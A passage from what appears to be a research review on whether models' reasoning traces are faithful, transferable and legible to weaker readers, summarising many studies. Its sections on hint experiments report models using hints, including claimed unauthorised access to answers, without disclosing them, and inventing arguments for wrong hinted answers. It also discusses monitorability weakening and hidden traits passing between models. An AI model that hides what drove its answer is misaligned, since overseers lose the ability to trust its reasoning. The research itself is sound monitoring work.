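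This matters for the transfer experiments because several of the receivers (the R1-Qwen and R1-Llama models and OpenThinker-7B) learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. If DeepSeek-R1 has a peculiar way of setting up equations, these models may share it and could therefore follow each other's traces more easily. Such a pattern would look independent of any one model even though it came from DeepSeek-R1.

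### Rewording a model's own reasoning

A model could depend on a recognisable habit in its reasoning, or the habit could have no effect on its answers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how much models depend on the exact text of their reasoning by altering traces partway through. They took correct traces from nine open models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace after about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of its length, made one of seven changes, and let the model that wrote it continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

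Two changes preserved the meaning. In one, another model added a correct step, and in the other it paraphrased everything up to the cut. Two more added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a trace about something else.

The models usually recovered from the text researchers inserted. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. When the researchers inserted a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, R1-Qwen-14B wrote that this had nothing to do with a two-digit number and returned to the problem. Results were similar on 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

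Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it was meant to preserve every fact. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Sentences expressing doubt about the preceding reasoning made up 15.3 per cent of the unaltered traces but only 6.8 per cent of the paraphrased text. When the models continued from the paraphrased text, their writing was similarly confident, with 7.6 per cent of sentences expressing doubt. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22 to 62 per cent shorter. The other two wrote traces more than three times as long, though one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote even longer ones after every other kind of change.

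On the logic problems, the researchers tested this explanation by adding "Wait" immediately after each change. This raised robustness by 20.5 points when the change was unrelated reasoning inserted at the earliest cut. When the change was a paraphrase, it raised robustness by only 3.0 points at the earliest cut and 0.2 at the latest. Words of doubt therefore affect what the model writes next, but they may not account for all the harm from paraphrasing.

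The comparison between style and content is also uneven, because a paraphrase replaced the whole trace up to the cut, while each of the other changes affected one step. An ordinary chat model wrote the paraphrases and could have dropped a useful detail. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand and judged that the meaning had survived, so large losses are unlikely, but small ones are still possible.

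A human reader can easily discard the word "wait". It contains nothing about kidneys or token games, and a doctor could delete every instance without losing a step of the formula. But it can make the model more likely to check its work as it continues writing. The jump that Bachmann and colleagues found at the word "corresponding" is similar.

### When another model takes over

Von Recum and colleagues also altered traces at the 30 per cent mark and let a different model continue them. The table shows how often the model that finished the trace was robust.

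| Who finished the trace | R1-Qwen-1.5B began it | R1-Llama-8B began it | QwQ-32B began it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

A model that depended heavily on its own habits should do clearly best when finishing a trace it began itself. QwQ did slightly better with its own, R1-Llama-8B did practically as well with QwQ's as with its own, and R1-Qwen-1.5B did worst with its own. Changing the model that began the trace moved the result by about 3 points at most, compared with more than 30 for changing the model that finished it.

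This is decent evidence that the first third of these traces contained little that only the model that wrote them could use. But all three models could already solve the problems and still had most of the reasoning to write, so a poor opening could do only limited harm. Pal and colleagues used medical problems that the models often failed, and the model that provided the trace kept an advantage on those.

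### Text whose meaning may not matter

Some traces may help a model without working as an explanation for anyone. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search procedure, so a program could check whether each step in a model's trace was valid. Models trained on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. The researchers also trained models on traces unrelated to the maze being solved. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

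In that experiment, a reader would have been wrong to take the trace as an account of the maze. The implications are less clear for large reasoning models, which start from enormous amounts of human writing. The meaning of a trace evidently affects their answers in many cases. OpenT's score on the medical problems more than doubled with OSS's traces, and OSS's score fell by almost half with NRR's. If any text of the right shape and length had the same effect, it wouldn't matter so much which model provided the trace.

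Large reasoning models sometimes write text that others can't follow. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found garbled passages in the traces of most of the models tested, followed by readable answers. Accuracy fell sharply when a model had to answer from the readable parts alone, which suggests that it used the garbled parts too. However, across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility was not clearly related to accuracy.

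A garbled passage could contain a correct general formula in shorthand that only the model can decode, like the trace for the woman of 60. It could also be filler that contains no pattern but gives the model more steps of computation before it answers. Someone could test which it is by changing one part of the shorthand, such as the symbol that seems to stand for 0.85. If the answer moves from 68 to 80, the symbol probably stands for the factor for women.

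Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe an even less visible kind of model-specific content in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it generate data with no connection to the trait that a reader could see, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on this data acquired the trait too, but generally only if both had started from the same base model.

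The hidden traits mostly stay within one model family, but a visible manner of writing can pass between families through training, as in the experiment where Qwen picked up habits from both Llama and Gemma. Neither experiment shows what happens when a receiver only reads a trace, because reading doesn't change the receiver's weights. Still, Cloud and colleagues' result means that a text can contain idiosyncratic patterns even when it appears to have none.

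### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can also be peculiar to the model that wrote it because of what is missing from it. In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint about the answer. The hint could be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, an answer placed in what looked like metadata, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints were right and others were wrong.

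The researchers counted only cases where the model had used the hint. Claude's traces mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that reported it, and omissions were more common on harder questions.

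Anthropic expected that training a model on difficult mathematics and coding would make its answers depend more on its trace, and that mentions would become more frequent. Mentions initially rose by 63 per cent on one test and 41 per cent on another, relative to the starting rate, but then levelled off at rates of 28 and 20 per cent. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, later compared several model families and training domains, and found that the training data strongly affects whether early training of this type makes traces reflect the model's computation. Anthropic's plateau may therefore be partly due to its particular mix of problems.

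In another test, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings fewer than 2 per cent of traces mentioned them. Many traces instead contained arguments for the wrong option. In one example, the question was which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint pointed to fish. The model wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

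Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a larger follow-up with 9,154 trials on 11 models. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, 20.7 per cent of 1,908 responses mentioned the hint. The rate ranged from 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding one model with very few trials. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4 per cent of the time.

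Mehta's 20.7 per cent measures something different from Anthropic's similar figures, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. If a model works out that 15 + 27 is 42 despite a bogus note giving 40, its trace can omit the note without leaving out anything that determined the answer. In addition, most of the 11 models were classed as chat models, so their responses were not the kind of trace that a large reasoning model writes before it answers.

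The 99.4 per cent is weak evidence for Mehta's interpretation that models notice hints and choose not to report them. The follow-up question came in the same conversation, so a model could have gone back and found the hint only when asked. A direct question about hints may also be enough to prompt a yes. When Mehta instructed models to report any hints in a control test that contained none, 68.2 per cent of responses counted as reporting one. That number is uncertain too, because a program classified the responses by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata". If the control used the same rule, "I see no hints here" would have counted as a report.

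### A hint can act through the trace

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that an omission doesn't always make a trace unfaithful. If a hint shapes a trace but isn't mentioned in it, they say, the trace may be incomplete rather than false. No explanation lists every cause. A doctor who writes down a dose calculation, for example, doesn't usually record which lecture taught her the formula.

Suppose the question about the woman of 60 includes a remark that a senior doctor got 80. The model's trace leaves out the factor of 0.85, arrives at 80 and never mentions the doctor. This trace would count as unfaithful in Anthropic's test. Its calculation may still have produced the answer, but the trace doesn't show why the model left out the factor.

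One could check by giving a fresh copy of the model the same trace and the question without the hint. If the copy answers 80, the trace was enough to produce the hint's effect. If it puts the 0.85 back and answers 68, the hint probably affected the answer more directly, and the calculation concealed this. Low rates of mention are compatible with both cases, so the 25 and 39 per cent are better read as measures of how often traces mention an influence than of how often they misdescribe the reasoning.

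The objection doesn't hold for every trace. Anthropic describes cases where the model works towards one option, then abruptly switches to the hinted one without giving a reason. The written steps can't have carried the hint's influence in these cases, because none of them leads to the final answer. Anthropic also acknowledges that its questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, and that it may be harder for a model to leave out its real reasoning on problems where it needs to write the steps down.

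That protection may shrink as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a written trace, and that some changes of architecture also improved this ability. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring to become harder. If a model can settle on 68 before it writes anything, more of its traces could be explanations added after the fact.

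Developers can push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading the trace T reduces uncertainty about the answer Y to a question q:

information = H(Y | q) − H(Y | q, T)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If a model answers 68 half the time and 80 the other half, H(Y | q) is 1 bit. If its trace always makes clear which answer is coming, the trace carries that full bit. Bakker and Anwar report that their training made traces and outputs more consistent in every setting they tried.

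The formula doesn't include the correct answer, and the training doesn't require it. A trace that leads clearly to 80 carries as much information as one that leads clearly to 68. Such training can make a trace a better guide to what the model that wrote it will answer, but it doesn't directly favour true rules over false ones.

### Why an unfaithful trace can still state a true rule

Even if these experiments show that a trace is unfaithful, it can still explain the problem correctly. A faithful trace can also be wrong about the problem.

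Suppose the question about the woman includes a note that the answer key gives 68, and the model answers 68 because of the note. A tester confirms this by changing the 68 in the note to 75, which changes the model's answer to 75. The original trace doesn't mention the note and explains the Cockcroft-Gault formula in plain words, including the 0.85 factor for women. The trace is misleading about how the model reached its answer, but a doctor who applies the formula to other patients still gets the right values.

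Now suppose another model takes a shortcut and subtracts 4 from the patient's weight. Its trace reads "72 − 4 = 68". When a tester changes the weight to 90, the model answers 86. When the tester leaves the weight at 72 and changes the 4 in the trace to a 10, it answers 62. The trace accurately shows what determined the answer, but the shortcut is a bad heuristic. It works fairly well for women of 60 with a creatinine of 1.0, since the formula gives 85 at 90 kg. For a woman of 80 who weighs 72 kg, however, the formula gives 51 and the shortcut still gives 68.

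A trace can still be both unfaithful and false. When a wrong hint determines the answer, a trace that argues for that answer must contain a mistake or a gap, as the argument about fish does. Anthropic's reward experiment and Mehta's trials used only wrong hints, so they would tend to produce traces with both faults. A reader can catch many of these by checking the answer or the steps, without knowing about the hint. When the hint is right, the trace can be a sound explanation that the model didn't need to reach its answer.

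Faithfulness matters more when a reader can't check the rule directly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to 95 of 100 hard problems, and the same new idea appears in every trace. If the model used the idea to get those answers, its success is good evidence for the idea. If it got the answers some other way and added the idea afterwards, its success shows only that it is good at these problems. A doctor can test the kidney formula on all 100 patients herself, so she doesn't need to know how the model worked. A mathematician may have no way to test a vaguely stated idea, and would then need to know whether the model used it.

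## Does an explanation of one case help with new cases?

In one puzzle, a coin starts heads up, Craig flips it, Alice does not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. One model's trace might list the coin's positions as "heads, tails, tails". Another's might use the rule that an odd number of flips turns the coin over. Any capable receiver will answer correctly after reading either trace, so consistency and transfer accuracy on this puzzle don't distinguish them. But only the second trace contains a rule that also works for a new case, such as a puzzle with thirty people.

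A tester can separate the two by giving a reader the explanation of case A and then asking about case B. The reader may be able to answer B unaided, so the test needs a control:

gain = accuracy on B after reading the explanation of A − accuracy on B without it

A reader's "accuracy" on a new case can mean how often they predict the answer of the model that wrote the explanation, or how often they give the right answer. Researchers have mostly studied predictions of the model, although only right answers show that an explanation is general.

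### Predicting what the model will answer

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reader predict a model's answers to altered questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured it for explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their procedure was:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it answers "yes" to whether eagles can fly, because all birds can fly.
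2. A language model writes related questions, such as whether penguins can fly.
3. A reader infers from the explanation what the model would answer, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle the question.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

The score, which they call precision, covers only the set C of questions that the explanation settles. If h(x) is the reader's prediction for question x and M(x) is the model's answer, then:

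precision = (1/|C|) × Σ 1[h(x) = M(x)]

On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77 and 84 per cent. In one failure, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 said it is not hard to find there. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was (0.012), although different people's ratings correlated with each other (0.388).

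A figure of 77 to 84 per cent is hard to judge because a reader who guesses on yes/no questions is right half the time. Later studies therefore ask the reader to predict twice, before and after seeing the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses this design. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also uses it, with both people and models as readers.

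Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. In most tasks, the model read a short description of a person and made a yes/no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Case B was another real record that differed in at most two features. Five other models acted as readers. The researchers expressed the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

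normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A reader who improves from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, has a normalised gain of one third. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with normalised gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion held when readers saw the model's reasoning trace instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

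Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so between 88 and 95 per cent of it remained, depending on the family. The researchers emphasise the loss, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The gain that remained matters more to the question of general and idiosyncratic patterns, because it shows that most of what helped the readers was not peculiar to the model whose answers they were predicting. As in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the remaining gain may partly reflect shared errors, because the score does not compare predictions with the correct answers.

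For the ten models with a reported rate, between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of explanations led all five readers to a wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men.

### Mistakes in ordinary conversations

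Yes/no judgements about short records are an easy setting, because a reader can see every feature that might matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in longer and messier prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Their system, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
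2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate model judges how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused most of the errors.

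The experiments also provide test questions. A reader sees the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, then estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Even the false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought each one was worth testing.

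Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did and gave the replies to five reader models. On this test, the readers did no better with the replies than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on CHIVE's explanations. The new replies helped weak readers but made strong readers worse, because the Qwen models confidently named specific edits that often had no effect.

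The conflict with Mayne and colleagues probably comes from differences between the tasks, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A model that judges heart disease from a dozen listed features can name the ones it relied on. Identifying which words in a long prompt caused a mistake it didn't notice may be much harder. The controls also differed. CHIVE's readers had already seen the model's full response, which may contain much of what an explanation would add.

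The two studies' findings on self-knowledge also differ. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same experimental results about one of the two models, then repeated this with results about the other. Neither model learned to predict its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both findings could be right, because this test measures what models learn from training on their behaviour, while Mayne and colleagues compared explanations from models without such training.

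Training can also improve explanations for one kind of new case but do little for others. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) told models that a simulator would read their reasoning and try to predict their answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the method gained 35 points when the alteration was a planted hint, but only 2 points on a broader set of questions.

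CHIVE also found reasoning traces that would mislead a reader about new cases. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. A reader who believed this would expect the same choice in any order of the list, but when the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it only 4 times in 30.

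In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and 27 of the 30 traces didn't mention how it would portray him. Karvonen and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't estimate how common they are.

### Predicting the model is not the same as being right

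Gemma's mistake shows why a good prediction of the model may be no guide to the problem. Two explanations are available, and each succeeds at a different task:

| Explanation | Predicts Gemma's answers? | Gives the right range? |
|---|---|---|
| The names "max" and "min" mislead Gemma | Yes: usually wrong with those names, usually right with a and b | No: it doesn't describe what the function does |
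| The function returns whole numbers from min to min + max − 1 | Only when the names are neutral | Yes, whatever the names are |

A programmer who wants to use the function needs the explanation of the code, while someone deciding when to trust Gemma needs the explanation of its mistake. Only the explanation of Gemma's mistake scores well on counterfactual simulatability.

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers to new cases even if the rule it gives is false. For example, a reader who relies on the rule "all birds can fly" will correctly predict the answer of a model that says penguins can fly.

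Predicting a model's answers and finding the correct ones are more similar goals when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of new cases correctly and a reader predicts its answers 90 per cent of the time. The model is wrong on 5 per cent of cases and the reader mispredicts it on 10 per cent, so the reader's predictions must match the correct answer on at least 85 per cent. The reader might have got some of these right without the explanation, so the tester still has to subtract the reader's score without it.

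### Turning traces into reusable advice

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the useful part of a trace can help a model answer correctly. It used "reasoning abstractions", short texts that describe a technique, a fact or a common mistake. To make them, a Qwen3 model attempted a problem several times, and the stronger model o4-mini read the attempts and summarised what was useful. A solver model then received the problem together with the abstraction.

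To check whether the abstraction revealed the answer, the researchers gave it to a model without the problem and sampled 16 answers, none of which was correct. This rules out an abstraction that states the answer, but not one that gives an intermediate result specific to that problem.

Abstractions helped with mathematics problems when they were detailed, written by o4-mini, and given to a solver capable enough to follow them. Most other combinations produced no gain. On 37 tasks from other areas, including law, abstractions improved performance by 30 per cent on average.

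Qu and colleagues also used 90 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. With one attempt at each puzzle, Qwen3-4B solved 14.0 per cent without an abstraction and 18.0 per cent when given an abstraction, a difference of about four puzzles. With 16 attempts, it solved 24.7 and 33.2 per cent, a difference of about eight puzzles.

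In the mathematics experiments, o4-mini wrote the successful abstractions and other models used them, so the text didn't depend on one model's private shorthand. But o4-mini is much stronger than those models, and it may have added knowledge that the Qwen3 traces didn't contain. The experiments also only compared solving problems with an abstraction to solving them without one, so they can't show whether advice about a different problem, or any sensible advice, would have helped as much.

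The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two models together, one to write abstractions and the other to solve problems with them. Both models earned a reward when the solver answered correctly. The researchers report an average improvement of 44 per cent on AIME 2025 over DAPO, a method that trains models to write long traces without abstractions. The abstraction writer could earn its reward by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer, so the researchers instructed it not to and used another model to check whether it had.

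All these abstractions were made for the problem that the solver then had to answer, so they are more like hints for that problem than lessons from an earlier one. Qu and colleagues write that abstractions allow models to generalise across problems with a similar structure, but testing that would require giving the solver an abstraction made for one problem and asking it to solve another.

Systems with a memory carry text from one problem to the next. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) let models keep notes while working through a series of questions. One task was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent of the puzzles without notes and 99 per cent with them, after writing and saving a Python program that finds the solution. The same model wrote and read the notes, so this was not a transfer between models. But the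 saved program is general, since anyone can run it on four new numbers.

An explanation can also help a model solve new problems faster. Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, extracted short instructions from past traces and supplied the relevant ones with new problems. The models wrote up to 46 per cent fewer reasoning tokens, with the same or better accuracy. A model that can already solve a problem may gain little accuracy from a reminder of how to do it, even if the reminder is correct and general.

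### Correct procedures that readers fail to extend

An explanation can contain a general pattern and still fail to help with new cases because the reader can't apply the pattern. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) showed this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* using procedures written by people for Blocksworld, a planning task in which a model must move blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. Their worked examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, but they then asked for stacks of up to 20.

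The table gives the share of correct plans on 261 problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.

| What the model received with the problem | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Solved examples without reasoning | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Reasoning that works for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
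| Reasoning that works for building one stack | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

GPT-4 scored about 50 points higher with the one-stack reasoning than with similar examples that gave only the solutions. But accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure is the same at any height. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns in the examples and did not learn a general procedure.

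The paper also argues that only very specific reasoning helps. Its table supports this less well, because GPT-4 did almost as well with general reasoning that applies to any Blocksworld problem as with more specific reasoning, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general reasoning.

The coin puzzle was the exception. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy first fell below 90 per cent at 31. Over all the coin puzzles, it scored 56.4 per cent when it answered directly and 98.9 per cent with worked examples. It also scored 95.7 per cent when the researchers only told it to think step by step, and 96.8 per cent when the worked examples contained incorrect reasoning. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from writing out the steps, which the model already knew how to do, rather than from learning the rule from the examples.

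Stechly and colleagues reject the idea that the models understood the procedure for long arithmetic expressions but made more slips as the number of steps grew. Their evidence is that every model they checked solved all 118 possible single steps correctly. This suggests they are right but doesn't prove it, since a model can add 5 and 1 perfectly in isolation and still copy the wrong number from the middle of a long expression.

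Reasoning models have since done much better on ordinary Blocksworld problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of a standard set without any examples, but only about 24 per cent of a harder set with 6 to 20 blocks and longer plans. Models have improved a lot since o1-preview, so its failures are poor evidence about what current models can do with a written procedure.

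### When the answer is itself a rule

Instruction Induction comes closer than the other dataset that Pal and colleagues used to testing whether a trace is general, because its answers are rules. Each question gives five input-output pairs, and the answer must be a rule that someone could apply to a sixth input, not a list of intermediate results for one pair.

Even so, five pairs can fit more than one rule. One task is to find the word with the most vowels and return its number of consonants. For the list "education, table, dog", the answer is 4, because "education" has five vowels and four consonants. "Education" is also the longest word, so a model might wrongly infer that it should count the consonants in the longest word. For the list "queue, strength, cat", the correct answer is 1, from "queue", but the longest-word rule gives 7, from "strength".

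The right rule and the longest-word rule differ by only a few words, so the wrong one could receive a fairly high BERTScore. Honovich and colleagues (2022), who created the dataset, also had a model carry out each instruction on new inputs and checked the outputs. That method would show that the longest-word rule is wrong if the inputs included a list like "queue, strength, cat".

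## Which traces can weaker models and people use?

How useful a trace is depends on the reader as well as the text. GPT-4, for example, was given a correct procedure for stacking blocks and still failed once the stacks grew tall. Many readers are weaker than the model that wrote the trace. Developers want small, cheap models to check the work of large ones, and a scientist who reads a trace for new ideas is weaker than the model, at least on that problem. Researchers call a trace legible if a weaker reader can follow it, but they don't agree on how to measure legibility.

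### Scoring every prefix of a trace

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) call a trace legible if a weaker model can finish the problem from part of it. They cut traces into prefixes, much as Cheng and colleagues did, but used the results to score the model that wrote the trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which had learned to write long traces.

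Each receiver read longer and longer prefixes and could write up to 1,024 tokens of its own before answering. The researchers kept only problems that all 12 providers had solved, so no provider benefited from an easier set. Let μ(x) be the share of correct answers after x per cent of the trace, averaged over problems and receivers, and let X be the set of 50 prefix lengths from 2 to 100 per cent. First-order transfer utility is the average over all lengths:

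first-order utility = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x)

If there were only five lengths, with scores of 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent, the provider's overall score would be 60 per cent. A provider that sets out its method early scores higher than one that leaves the decisive step until the end. But a provider that opens with the answer could score higher still. If the trace for the 60-year-old woman began with "68", a receiver could copy that number at every length.

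To guard against this, Roytburg and colleagues added a second score. For each trace, they recorded the prefix length at which the receiver first answered correctly. If h(x) is the share of traces for which this happened at length x, then:

second-order utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

This is the entropy of h, which measures how spread out the first successes are, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if they all occur at the same length and 1 if they are spread evenly over all lengths. A provider would score 0 if its traces always opened with the answer or always revealed nothing until the last line.

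This guard against copying is incomplete because h combines many traces. A provider could score close to 1 without any reasoning in its traces by inserting a bare answer at a random point in each one. In a more convincing check, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated first-order utility using only prefixes in which the correct answer had not yet appeared. The new ranking of providers had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old one, where 1 means the same order, so copying doesn't explain most of the ranking.

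The ranking of providers also changed little with the receiver or the subject. Rankings from the two receivers correlated at 0.90, and rankings from different sets of problems correlated at 0.81 on average. Some providers therefore write traces that are easier for different weak models to use, which would be unlikely if usability depended on how well a particular provider's traces suited a particular receiver.

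### Do more accurate models write more usable traces?

The table lists the 12 providers from most to least accurate. Rank 1 is the highest score for utility and the shortest trace for length.

| Provider | Accuracy | First-order utility | Second-order utility | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
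| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, and report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern well, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are near the top for both accuracy and utility. The ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 12 models. The published figure probably counts each model once per set of problems. Its narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, can't reflect how much the result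 might change with 12 different models.

The comparison also leaves out an advantage of accurate models, because it covers only problems that every provider solved. On a new problem, the more accurate provider's trace is more likely to be right.

The length of a model's traces predicts their first-order utility better than the model's accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens per trace and ranked second for utility, while Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 and ranked seventh. A long trace may include small steps that a strong model could skip but a weak one needs. It may also repeat the same reasoning several times, so that the key steps appear well before the end. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote long traces in which 16 to 31 per cent of sentences closely repeated an earlier one. A developer who shortens traces to save money could therefore remove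 text that a weaker reader needs.

Usable traces can also be easier to check. Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model insert a wrong answer halfway through a trace and carry it through to the conclusion. Weak models then judged whether traces were correct. In mathematics, the traces they flagged as wrong were more often actually wrong when the provider had high first-order utility. With Phi-3-Mini as the judge, the correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for the providers' own errors. This could ease worries about shared errors, because a reader who can follow a trace may also notice where it goes wrong.

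On the science questions, no such relation remained once the researchers accounted for length. Their explanation is that a weak model can redo a line of algebra but can't work out a scientific fact it never learned. Likewise, in the woman's kidney calculation, a small model can check that 80 times 0.85 is 68, but it can notice a missing 0.85 only if it already knows the formula.

### Reusability mixes help with harm

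In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave ten small models whole reasoning traces written by four models. They used five sets of questions on arithmetic, science, common sense and multi-step logic.

Their reusability score covers only questions the provider answered correctly. If the receiver gets a question wrong on its own, it reads the provider's trace, and the question counts as helped if the receiver then answers correctly. If the receiver gets the question right on its own, it reads a corrupted version of the trace, with a few steps changed to lead to a wrong answer. The question counts as harmed if the receiver then answers incorrectly.

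reusability = 100 × (helped + harmed) / (questions the provider answered correctly)

Verifiability is how often the receiver gives the provider's answer after reading its trace:

verifiability = 100 × (questions with matching answers) / (all questions)

This is a form of cross-model consistency. The table gives the scores for GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and ARC-Challenge (science questions).

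| Provider | GSM8K: accuracy | Reusability | Verifiability | ARC: accuracy | Reusability | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 93 | 66 | 79 | 93 | 36 | 50 |
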